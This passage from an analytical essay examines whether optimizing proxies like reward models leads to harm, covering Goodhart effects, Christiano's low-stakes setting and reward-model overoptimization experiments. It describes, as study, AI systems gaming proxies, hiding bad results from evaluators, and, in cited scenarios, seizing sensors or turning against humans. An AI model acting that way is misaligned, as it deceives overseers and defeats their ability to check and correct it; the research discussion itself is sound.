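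The experiment shows that a different selection procedure can produce more steering even when the score stays the same, though it isn't evidence of how much real recommenders change people, because the researchers built that influence into the toy world. A company that runs two recommenders for six months and keeps the one whose users watch more is selecting in a broadly similar way. The company selects the winner on users the winner has already changed, so no network has to carry a goal into unfamiliar conditions, even if the winner might seem from outside to have had a long-term plan for its audience. This is probably the best case for premise 5, because it shows how long-term effects can build up through short-term decisions.

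### The low-stakes setting

Christiano proposed a way to study bad objectives separately from novelty. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small set of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect data and retrain. The definition excludes systems that could quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. When inputs change in a low-stakes setting, a system may do badly for a while, but engineers retrain it before its mistakes add up to much.

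He also states a target for the total loss, compared with a system that does what people want throughout. Suppose the system makes T decisions, and let ρ be the most that one decision can change total value if all later decisions are good. Let k be the retraining delay, counted in decisions, so that engineers can use all data up to decision t before the system makes decision t + k. The total loss should then be at most a constant times ρk√T.

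The bound on total loss grows with the square root of T, so the bound on average loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks as decisions accumulate. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, a million decisions lose at most 100,000 in total, or 0.1 each. A hundred million lose at most 1,000,000, or 0.01 each. With only 10,000 decisions, the bound is uninformative because it allows a loss of 1 each, which is the most any decision can lose anyway. For the video service, we can treat each day's recommendations as a single decision and set k = 1. Ten years is about 3,650 decisions, and the square root of that is about 60. The total loss from a decade of new formats and new users would then be no more than that of about 60 of the worst possible days.

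Christiano argues for the bound by first valuing each decision on the assumption that every later decision will be good. The total loss is then the sum of what each decision loses compared with the good alternative. For learners that act, see how they did and adjust, such a sum is known to grow no faster than √T if the error function is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training can get stuck. The error functions of neural networks aren't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them anyway, because the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find, and poor training would handicap good and bad systems alike. He says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise. The bound is therefore a reasonable conjecture for neural networks.

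### Retraining on the wrong objective

This argument assumes that training measures V. If training measures the proxy U instead, then by the same argument the system will approach the best possible score on U. Retraining removes errors caused by novelty and fits the system more closely to U.

Suppose, using an invented figure, that the policy with the best proxy score loses 0.05 of true value per decision compared with the policy that is best for people. Suppose also that the system's true value approaches that of the best proxy policy as its score does. After a million decisions with ρ = 1 and k = 100, the bound still allows a loss of 0.1 per decision from slow learning, which is more than the loss from the proxy. After a hundred million decisions, slow learning accounts for at most 0.01 per decision. The proxy accounts for 0.05, or five million in total, and more retraining does not reduce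 that loss.

One commenter on Christiano's proposal noted that it still requires generalization. The system no longer has to make large leaps into new conditions, but the training signal still has to be right in those conditions. In the video service, the recommender can adapt to the society of year ten, while "watched to the end" is still the measure from year one. Christiano's definition also counts each decision's effects on everything that follows, including people's tastes, but a count of today's finished clips omits those effects.

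But the loss of 0.05 is measured against an ideal system, while premise 2 requires that people be worse off than before the service existed. A recommender could fall well short of the ideal for ten years and still leave its users better off than they were before.

Christiano thinks AI can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, things could still gradually go very badly. A later reviewer of the proposal was more optimistic and thought that existing techniques had mostly solved the low-stakes problem, though not to the standard of a formal proof. As some confirmation, the reviewer pointed out that AI risk scenarios now rely more on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly. This is weak evidence, because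 a shift in what researchers worry about doesn't show that anyone can write down a correct objective for a police force or an economy. Even if there were a perfect method for giving a system the right objective, a company could still choose profit instead.

### Evaluation breakdown

Some alignment researchers distinguish two ways ordinary training could produce systematically harmful systems. Evaluation breakdown happens when a system's behavior becomes too sophisticated for the human or program that scores it. The system can then earn good scores by hiding bad results and controlling what the evaluator sees. This bad behavior is already present in training, but nobody recognizes it. High-level distribution shift happens when the basic workings of a domain stay the same but the wider situation becomes one that training never covered closely enough. The system remains competent but does something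 nobody intended. For example, it might begin to commit fraud once it can get away with it, or continue to maximize a company's growth during a national emergency.

Frequent retraining turns many failures caused by novel situations into failures caused by faulty evaluation. When creators of clips learn to cheat their viewers, the recommender is at first handling a situation that was not in its training data. By the next night, the data includes these clips, and the proxy rewards the recommender for promoting them. From then on, the fault lies with the evaluation. The failure requires no deception by the recommender, because the service never measured whether people were glad they had watched.

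Part I of *What failure looks like* mostly describes evaluation breakdown. Part II depends on high-level distribution shift, because the influence-seeking systems turn against humans only in a crisis. The 2021 story describes evaluation breakdown until the machines seize the sensors, which is a distribution shift.

One critic has objected that the distinction explains little, because the real world is always changing and any catastrophe is outside the training data by definition. The critic added that a system might become intelligent enough to notice that it could turn on its developers, without any change in its environment. The reply was that this case still fits the distinction, because either the evaluators can't tell that the new behavior is harmful or the behavior appears in situations that training didn't include. In both cases, the system's good behavior when it was weaker is poor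 evidence of how it will behave now that it is stronger.

The reply seems right, but it makes premise 3, which says that people do not correct the problem, harder to defend in the gradual stories. To satisfy premise 5, nearly all of the harm in these stories has to come from evaluation breakdown, which means that training repeatedly rewarded the harmful behavior. The evidence would then be available every day for years to anyone who measured something other than the proxy.

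## Selecting on a noisy proxy: regressional Goodhart

Premise 2 is that strong optimization of a proxy in familiar conditions pushes true value below the status quo. The simplest possible cause is chance measurement error, because it requires no new kind of input, no change in what people want and no cheating. Selecting for such error is called the regressional Goodhart effect.

Suppose the video service has 1,000 candidate versions of a new recommender. The true value, V, of a version is how much better off it would leave the viewers. The service can't observe that, so it tries each version on a few hundred people for a week and asks how satisfied they are. Their average answer is the proxy, U. Some of these groups will happen to be in a good mood that week, so

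U = V + X,

where X is an error that averages zero. Assume for now that X is independent of V, which means that the quality of a version gives no information about the error in its score.

### Why the winner disappoints

A version can score well because it is good or because random error raised its score that week, and the top scorer out of 1,000 has usually benefited from both. The error averages zero across all the versions, but the winner's error is usually positive because the service chose it for its high score.

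We can calculate the size of the effect if V and X are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average version has a value of 0. Variances of independent quantities add, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's average score at about 4.58. Because V and X have the same distribution, each accounts for half of that score on average. The winner's expected V is therefore 2.29, and the other 2.29 is luck. If the service could have selected on V directly, the winner's expected V would have been 3.24.

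In general, the expected V of an option with score U is U multiplied by Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). With equal variances that fraction is one half, whatever the number of options:

| Options compared | Winner's score U | Winner's expected V | Expected V if V were visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

As the search grows, the winner's V falls further short of its score but also keeps rising. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post that first set out the four types, Garrabrant therefore calls the regressional type by far the most benign and advises choosing the top scorer. A second trial would give an unbiased estimate of V because its error is independent of the first trial's. The winner of the 1,000 would score about 2.29 in that trial.

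### Heavy-tailed error

These results depend on how rare extreme values are in a normal distribution. Of draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. A very high score therefore usually comes from a fairly high V together with a fairly high error, because a huge value of either alone would be much less likely. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the sum of two such quantities is very large, usually only one of them is very large.

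Suppose a rare software fault gives a few versions in every million a score in the thousands, and affects good and bad versions alike. If the service tests 1,000 versions, it will probably encounter no faulty ones and pick a good version. If it tests a hundred million, the winner will almost certainly have the fault, and its expected V will be no higher than that of a version picked at random. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post by Thomas and Kwa, describes the same pattern, in which mild selection raises expected V and stronger selection brings it back down because more of the winners owe their scores to error.

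If the error is independent of V, selecting on the proxy can't push expected V below the average of the options. Suppose an option must reach a minimum score. For any given amount of error, an option with a higher V is at least as likely to reach it as one with a lower V, so the options that pass are at least as good, on average, as the whole set.

### "Catastrophic Goodhart" in language models

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this reasoning to reward models, the learned reward functions used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers usually reduce the reward by a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its base version, the model before this training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers hope that the reward model is accurate enough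 for answers close to the base version's.

Heavy-tailed error can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose the probability that an answer from the base version earns a reward above x is 1/x³. A new version could behave like the old one 99% of the time and give answers with rewards above 1,000 the other 1%. The average reward would rise by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15. If the new version instead gave an answer with a reward above a million once in 100,000 times, the average would rise by the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0003. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount with almost no penalty. If V is light-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are very rare, the model's usefulness hardly changes because nearly all its answers are the same as before.

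Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic", meaning that the proxy reward is arbitrarily high while V is no higher than in the base version. A model that is exactly as useful after training as before would qualify. They also prove that if V and the error are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises expected V without limit. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), sampling n answers and keeping the best also avoids the severe form of the problem when the rewards are sub-Weibull, a class that includes some heavy tails but excludes power laws such as 1/x³.

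Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Each model scored 30,000 random strings, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Pythia's rewards on random strings and Starling's on the chat model's texts looked approximately normal, but Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for strings with unusually high rewards. If a language model produced the best of these 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.026, at a divergence of more than 13.

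This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the experiment measured rewards rather than errors, and no search could cover all possible strings. Independent light-tailed errors also can't make V fall, yet earlier experiments had found that true quality drops when training optimizes too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because the error in those experiments depended on V.

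### Benign, weak and strong regimes

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, asked whether U still correlates with V among the options with the very highest scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation is close to zero and strong if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign regime, in which the correlation fades but V still rises towards its maximum. Their "strong" regime is worse than the earlier paper's, because in it V falls to its minimum.

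| Regime | Expected V as selection gets stronger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Keeps rising | Normal V, normal error |
| Weak | Rises, then levels off | V between 0 and 1, independent exponential error |
| Strong, for El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Rises, then falls back to the average option | V between 0 and 1, independent power-law error |
| Strong, for Majka and El-Mhamdi | Falls to the lowest possible value | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when V is low |
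| Infinite | Falls without limit | Error with a heavier tail the worse the option is |

Independent error can produce a negative correlation because a power-law error tends to overshoot any threshold by an amount proportional to the threshold. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases, errors above x exceed it by two-thirds of x on average. To reach a score of 10, an option with V = 1 needs an error of at least 9, and it will overshoot by 6 on average. An option with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 and will overshoot by about 6.7. Among the options that reach 10, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with a correlation of 0.99 between U and V, selecting fewer than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

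### When the error depends on true value

In the last two rows of the table, V falls below the average option. This is only possible if the error depends on V, but dependence alone isn't enough. Suppose V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that under strong selection, expected V changes by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each unit of U. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the one half from the example above. The result is negative only if a + c, the covariance between U and V, is negative. So in the normal case, selection lowers V only if high scores went with low V from the start, and nobody would knowingly adopt such a proxy.

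When a proxy's error has heavy tails, the proxy can look sound and still lead to very bad choices. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is heavier at lower V. Expected V then falls without limit as selection on the proxy gets stronger.

In a simpler example, one version of the recommender in 1,000 is dangerous, with a V of −100, and the error in its score is equally likely to be +200 or −200. The error still averages zero for both dangerous and ordinary versions, but half of the dangerous ones score +100, far above any ordinary version. The service has about a 5% chance of choosing a dangerous version if it tests 100 versions, and over a 99% chance if it tests 10,000.

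There are reasons to expect some dependence in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that more complicated plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. But it notes that some very good plans are easier to evaluate, such as those with a formal proof. Errors can also be concentrated in a few options, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows for models that predict the results of different treatments. If only one patient in 10,000 received a treatment, a 10-unit error in predicting its result adds just 0.01 to the model's mean squared error on past data. A program that searches for the treatment with the best predicted result may then choose that one.

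El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated recommenders for a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have recently watched. The proxy underestimated this drift. They compared 100,000 recommenders that adjusted to the user's answers at different speeds, and found a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and true scores. The recommender with the best proxy score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best true score was 56,539. 
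Choosing by proxy therefore missed a large gain, but we can't tell from these scores whether the user was worse off than with no recommender.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human goals are too complex to write down in full, so the error can grow in any of the many directions the proxy doesn't constrain. Without a full description of the goal, nobody can measure the tail of the error, so nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful. They conclude that developers need to limit optimization.

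The argument for caution is reasonable, but the claim about the default goes beyond the mathematics. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Being unable to rule out a heavy tail is also not evidence that there is one. Even a heavy tail would only bring V back to the average if the error were independent. V would fall below average only if the worst options were especially likely to get extreme scores. Maier and colleagues expect this because the proxy omits things people care about, which is a separate problem from chance error.

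### Whether the effect deserves the name

The regimes are also relevant to the objection in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that the regressional type isn't really Goodhart's law. The post uses Garrabrant's example of choosing basketball players by height. The tallest person is rarely the best player, but as long as taller people are better on average, height is as good a guide at the top of the range as anywhere else. The post suggests keeping the name for failures beyond the error we should expect from an imperfect correlation.

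This seems right for normally distributed errors. The correlation between U and V shrinks among the top scorers, but mainly because their scores differ so little. The post mentions this shrinkage as a technicality, while Majka and El-Mhamdi treat it as the distinguishing feature of their benign regime. With heavy-tailed errors, however, a measure that was useful across all the options becomes useless or misleading among the highest scorers, even when the error is independent. This closely resembles the collapse that Goodhart described.

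### From disappointment to harm

So far the comparison has been with the average option, but premise 2 compares the outcome with the status quo. If people are already doing much better than the average option, regressional effects could make them worse off.

This could happen if a proxy replaced careful human judgement. Suppose editors used to choose the recommender by studying 100 versions closely, with an error variance of only 0.25, which gave an expected V of 2.24. If the service fired the editors and chose among the same 100 versions by survey score, expected V would fall to 1.77. With normal errors, a larger search would make up for the loss. Choosing among 1,000 versions by survey would give 2.29, slightly better than the editors did, and machine learning makes large searches easy. With independent heavy-tailed errors, more search would eventually bring expected V back to 0, so viewers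 would on average lose everything that the editors' judgement had added, but no more. If the same thing happened in hospitals, courts and ministries, the total loss could be very large.

The other possibility is that the average option is terrible, since most random changes to a working system make it worse. Suppose the current recommender has a value of 0 and new versions average −3, with the same variances as before. The highest-scoring of 1,000 versions will score about 1.58, which looks like an improvement, but its expected V is −0.71. If the errors are normal, more search again solves the problem, because the highest-scoring of a million has an expected V of +0.44. The service could also avoid the harm by taking into account that most changes are bad, which with these figures means that a version is probably an improvement only if it scores above 3. If the errors were heavy-tailed, more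 search would bring expected V down towards −3 while the scores kept rising.

Small losses of this kind can accumulate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a proposed change that would lower true value by an amount e, when the test has a normal error with standard deviation e. If the developers accept the change whenever its measured effect is positive, the average error of an accepted change is about 1.53e. On average, an accepted change therefore appears to gain about 0.53e but actually loses e. If they test 100 such changes in sequence, they will accept about 16 and record a total gain of about 8e, while true value falls by about 16e. No single step does worse than the average option at that step, but the total loss has no limit. This is the purest case of premise 2 that chance error can produce, and it requires no novel situation. It is also fragile, because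 it assumes that every proposal is harmful and because a single fresh comparison with the original version would expose the loss.

The quality of the average option depends on where the options come from. If a system chose among all physically possible arrangements of a society, the average would be disastrous, so doing no worse than average could still mean disaster. But companies mostly test small variations on something that already works, and a language model's options are the answers its base version might give. For optimizers like these, the average option is probably mediocre rather than disastrous.

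Regressional effects alone can therefore make premise 2 true in particular cases, but they give little reason to expect it to hold in general. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also measures outcomes against the current level of performance. In its model, some proxy lets a sufficiently limited agent beat that level, but a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. With independent normal error, by contrast, greater search power only helps. Premise 2 requires errors that grow as the outcome gets worse, and these are more likely to come from a proxy that leaves out part of what people care about than from chance.

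## Pushing a proxy to its extreme: extremal Goodhart

A proxy that leaves something out can still track true value well wherever people have checked it, as height does in the basketball example. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. A coach who picked him for his height would have measured it correctly but relied on a pattern that holds among people of more ordinary height. This is the extremal Goodhart effect, in which the link between the proxy, U, and true value, V, no longer holds at the extreme.

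Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that fits only the range they observed. For example, a straight line can closely fit a short piece of a curve, but its error grows as selection moves further along the curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Wind speed, for instance, depends on height differently near the ground than above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Both require only selection, so they can happen without anyone interfering with whatever produces the proxy.

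### When the boundary decides

In Garrabrant's own geometric example, each option is a point with a value of U and a value of V. The two values are normally distributed and correlated, but only points inside a certain circle are possible. Someone draws many points and keeps the one with the highest U.

Suppose U and V each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the circle around the center has a radius of 4. The winner of 10 points then has an expected V of about 1.2, and the winner of 1,000 has about 2.1. More search then lowers the expected V, to about 1.5 for the winner of a million points and about 0.8 for the winner of a billion. An unlimited search finds the rightmost point of the circle, where U is 4 and V is 0. Without the circle, the winner of a billion would have an expected V of about 4.9.

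The correlation between U and V across all the points stays close to 0.8 because points near the right edge are so rare. Someone who tested the proxy on a few thousand options would have no reason to distrust it. What a search finds depends at first on the correlation and later on the limits of what is possible.

In this case V only falls back to the average of the options because of where the circle lies. If the circle were centered at V = −2, the rightmost point would also have a V of −2. Extremal effects can therefore push expected V below the average of the options, which independent chance error can't do.

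### Whether an extreme is a novel situation

Extremal effects may be compatible with premise 5, the claim that gradual failure needs no out-of-distribution goal pursuit, even though they occur only once the world has left the range where the old link held. In Garrabrant's example, the billionth point comes from the same distribution as the first, and only the winner is unusual. Of the five senses of novelty, the effect requires only a changed link between U and V. It doesn't require new kinds of input if the proxy can simply be counted. The hypothetical video service can count finished clips as accurately for an extreme recommender as for an ordinary one. If engineers reach the extreme recommender through thousands of small nightly changes, it may never have to act on anything far from the previous night's data.

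The situation is different when the proxy is itself a neural network, such as a reward model. An extreme option is then an unfamiliar input to that network, so the interpolation view implies that its score will be unreliable. This doesn't help the critic much, because unreliable scores can produce an extremal effect if the system under training finds answers that the reward model overrates. So people who think that networks perform badly far from their training data should expect learned proxies to become unreliable under strong optimization. They can still doubt that the optimizer itself remains competent at the extreme, since a system that malfunctions there won't raise the proxy either.

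### The features a proxy omits

Garrabrant's example leaves open why states at the edge of what is possible should be bad. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason: the things people care about compete for resources. In its model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as a population's health, wealth and free time. V rises with every feature, but so does the cost, and only states within a fixed budget are feasible. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The proxy depends on only some of the features. An optimizer gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

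Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so it could not yet have been at its maximum. The argument holds however much people care about the omitted feature, as long as the optimizer can take resources from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the optimizer had to leave the omitted features as they were, it could safely maximize any proxy that valued the remaining features correctly.

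They illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. V is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose that no feature can go below 0, and that the service starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement, and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so V is 16. As the service shifts resources evenly to revenue and engagement, V first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four features equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, with about 7.07 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for diversity or well-being. V falls because each gain in revenue and engagement takes more from diversity and well-being than the one before. Once revenue and engagement have reached 7, raising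 both by another hundredth of a point lowers diversity and well-being by about seven hundredths each.

A second theorem describes how bad the outcome can get under a condition called compactness. The condition is that, for any level of value, the set of states that are within the budget and worth at least that much is closed and bounded. Moving far enough in any direction then takes the world either outside the budget or below the chosen level of value. If the condition holds, maximizing the proxy will push V down to any given level or below it, however low that level is, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. The converse also holds. Roughly speaking, diminishing returns are enough for compactness, meaning that the more of a feature there already is, the less value another unit of resources adds, with the added value shrinking towards zero.

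### Too weak and too strong

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness doesn't explain when proxies do harm. His main example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). V is x + y, neither feature can go below 0, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

so each extra point of a feature costs twice as much as the point before. The best feasible state has x = y = log₂ 10, or about 3.32 each, with a V of 6.64. Since beauty is hard to measure, the proxy is x alone. It reaches its maximum when y is 0, which leaves 19 for happiness, so x is log₂ 19, or about 4.25. V is then also 4.25.

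Whether this is a loss depends on the starting point. People lose 1.75 if the optimizer starts at (3, 3), where V is 6, but gain 0.25 if it starts at (2, 2), where V is 4. The table follows an optimizer that starts at (3, 3), uses up the spare budget, and then takes from beauty.

| Happiness, x (the proxy) | Beauty, y | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
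| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The last quarter of a point of happiness costs two whole points of beauty.

Compactness holds in this example from any starting state, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. Neth therefore calls the condition too weak. The second theorem implies only that the outcome would be bad if the floor were low enough, and here the floor at 0 prevents the harm. If beauty could fall to −5, the optimizer would push it there to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and V would end at about −0.68.

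He also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any V that has a lowest possible level. If V could never fall below −100, for example, the states worth at least −100 would include every state within the budget. That set isn't compact, because the condition is applied without the floors and cutting a feature always saves money, so features can be cut without limit. But proxies can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by passing x + y through an S-shaped function whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The ranking of the states doesn't change, so the best one is still about (3.32, 3.32). Maximizing happiness still leaves no beauty, but compactness no longer holds.

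The second criticism matters for arguments about catastrophe because, if nothing is worse than everyone dying, V has a minimum and the theorem about unlimited losses doesn't apply. The first theorem still applies, because it doesn't assume anything about how low V can go.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, holds if every feasible state that maximizes V has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximizing the proxy pushes all the omitted features to their floors, so under this condition it can't produce the best outcome. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum. The proxy represents only some of them, and a good bargain probably wouldn't leave the rest with nothing.

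Minimal Balance fails in another of his examples, where x + y can be at most 5, V is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Maximizing y reduces x to its minimum, which also maximizes V. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that the outcome in their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal".

Premise 2 requires that people end up below the status quo baseline, not just short of the best possible world. This is covered by the Actual Balance condition, which holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, it implies that maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. In the example with happiness and beauty, no feasible state without beauty has V above 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where V is 6, and fails at (2, 2), where V is 4.

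The two conditions also require less of V. Compactness makes sense only if V measures how much better one state is than another. Actual Balance requires only that V rank states, and the ranking may have gaps. We can therefore ask whether Actual Balance holds for a real proxy without assigning a number to the value of friendship or political freedom. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. Existing arrangements often protect things that people don't measure.

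He measures the damage in two ways. Ideal proxy loss is the gap between the best feasible V and the V that the proxy produces, which is about 2.4 in his example. Actual proxy loss is the gap between today's V and the V that the proxy produces, so it is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 starting from (2, 2). If the effort of finding out what people truly value and maximizing that instead would itself reduce V by more than 2.4, they would do better with the proxy.

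Actual Balance seems true of most proxies that people worry about. A world with maximum profit and the lowest possible level of health, trust and freedom would surely be worse than ours. The argument therefore depends on the first theorem, which makes the questionable assumption that every feature only uses up resources. Many real features also help to produce the proxy. A company needs customers who trust it enough to buy and workers healthy enough to turn up, so the policy that maximizes profit will keep some trust and some health. The theorem applies fully only to features that contribute nothing to the proxy, or nothing beyond a certain level. Automation could make workers' health one of these features, since a company that needs no workers has no commercial reason to keep them healthy.

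### A very capable optimizer

Neither work specifies how capable the optimizer is, whereas *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* makes capability central. In its model, designers give an agent a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its actions affect the world and chooses whatever scores best.

The paper defines catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first, contemporary value, is the best result available to an agent that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. An untrained robot that falls over is useless but does little damage, so this baseline is roughly the value of things as they are. The second baseline is the result of giving a perfectly informed agent an objective unrelated to what people want. The agent would rearrange the world to meet that objective, and nearly all such arrangements are worthless to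 people. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between the two baselines.

The main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about people's preferences the objective must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold. This minimum is the product of two numbers. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second is 1/p, where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome most likely to be achievable. The second number is needed because any one good outcome the designers describe will probably turn out to be impossible, so they would need to describe many alternatives.

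For a coding agent, the paper estimates that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which would be far more than anyone could supply. But the estimate depends heavily on the inputs. If the threshold is 0.5 on the paper's scale of −1 to 1, an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers already train language models on much more data than that. The length of one description grows only with the logarithm of how rare acceptable outcomes are, so it reaches terabytes only if they are almost unimaginably rare.

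The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning how people feel about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences violate this assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version in which outcomes form groups, with values identical within each group and independent between groups. It argues that the required information would probably remain prohibitive, but leaves more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

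A further theorem, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents, whose behavior can move only a limited distance from the best uninformed behavior. However little information the designers can supply, some objective and some degree of optimization will together beat contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some of the equally promising uninformed policies turn out better than others. It does not imply that the objective a company actually uses is suitable, or that the gain is large.

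These results give little support to premise 5. The agent in the main theorem knows the consequences of actions that would put the world in a state nobody has seen, and it pursues its objective there just as competently. Supporters of the interpolation view deny that neural networks can do this. The paper also notes that developers usually deploy systems with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly optimize anything, and it leaves open when such systems are safe.

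### Overoptimization of reward models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested experimentally what happens when the proxy is a learned model. Using human judgements to measure V at every step of optimization was too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold score, as V. This gold model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. The score of a smaller model was U.

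They then optimized a language model's answers against U, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the original and optimized behavior. With both methods, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

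- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly it later bends downwards. Both depend on things like the size of the reward model.

The original model's average gold score is 0 by definition, so a negative average means worse answers than the original model's. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to 0 at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Further optimization would make the score negative, if the formulas still held. In one test of extrapolation, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

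Larger reward models and more comparison data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the gap between its proxy and gold scores, though the larger model gained less from optimization because it started from a better level. This is mild evidence against the idea that a more capable system automatically exploits its proxy more, but the comparison covered only two sizes.

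Gao and colleagues think extremal effects caused most of the decline. Independent normal error alone can't make the gold score fall, so the decline must have had another cause. They suggest that optimization produced answers unlike those the reward model had learned to judge. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model might learn that length is good without limit. The experiment didn't isolate this cause, and the researchers mention that a different distribution of errors could also produce a decline. But the explanation fits the finding that larger reward models, which presumably generalize better, have a smaller β.

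The prompts came from the same broad range of instructions throughout, and none gave the language model a new kind of task. Only its answers became unfamiliar, so the reward model was scoring novel inputs. Explaining the result doesn't require attributing a goal to the language model.

Some newer training methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

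A more recent experiment shows a larger fall in performance under a cruder proxy. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on how many citations, legal jargon terms and words an answer contained, not on whether it was correct. During training, the average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 new questions of the same 16 types, accuracy fell from 50%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

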